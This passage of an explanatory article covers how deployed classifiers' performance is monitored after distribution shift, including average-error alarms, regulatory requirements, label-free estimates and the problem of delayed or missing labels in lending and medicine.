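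Their monitor raises an alarm when the classifier's average error since deployment is demonstrably above its source error plus a tolerance. If the labelled inputs are a random sample, the monitor limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, whatever the shift. But the average can react slowly. If a classifier's error stays at its source level for 100 weeks and then rises by 20 points, the average takes another 34 weeks to exceed a tolerance of 5 points. A hospital that needs a faster response should also examine recent weeks separately.

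### Regulatory monitoring

Regulators ask developers to monitor performance but leave the choice of method largely open. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. The data must allow them to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including an appropriate level of accuracy. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance encourages makers of AI-enabled medical devices to plan how they will monitor performance after release.

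Flühmann and colleagues argue that hospitals could easily add label-free estimates to this kind of monitoring because the estimates need little computation. A provider could then use them to decide when to investigate, but not to confirm that accuracy is still adequate.

### When labels arrive late or never

Label-free estimates are easiest to justify where an audit is impossible or slow. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and by then it will have made thousands more loans. If the estimate falls in the meantime, the bank can tighten its limits or review applications by hand. In the census experiment, the test by Amoukou and colleagues raised its alarms about 430 cases after the shift began, on average.

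Waiting does not always produce usable labels. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring practice, notes that people may observe labels only for selected cases, or may change the labels by acting on a prediction. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If doctors treat a patient because a model predicts sepsis, the illness may not develop, and a correct warning then looks like a false alarm.

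A bank can learn how reliable its estimator has been by comparing old estimates with outcomes as they arrive. Those outcomes cover only the applicants it accepted and the kinds of shift that have already occurred. Approving a small random share of the applications it would normally reject would provide outcomes for that group too, but some of those loans would go bad. Where no such experiment is acceptable and labels never arrive, the estimate may be the only warning available. It is then safer to limit how much depends on the classifier, for example by letting it advise a person who makes the final decision.
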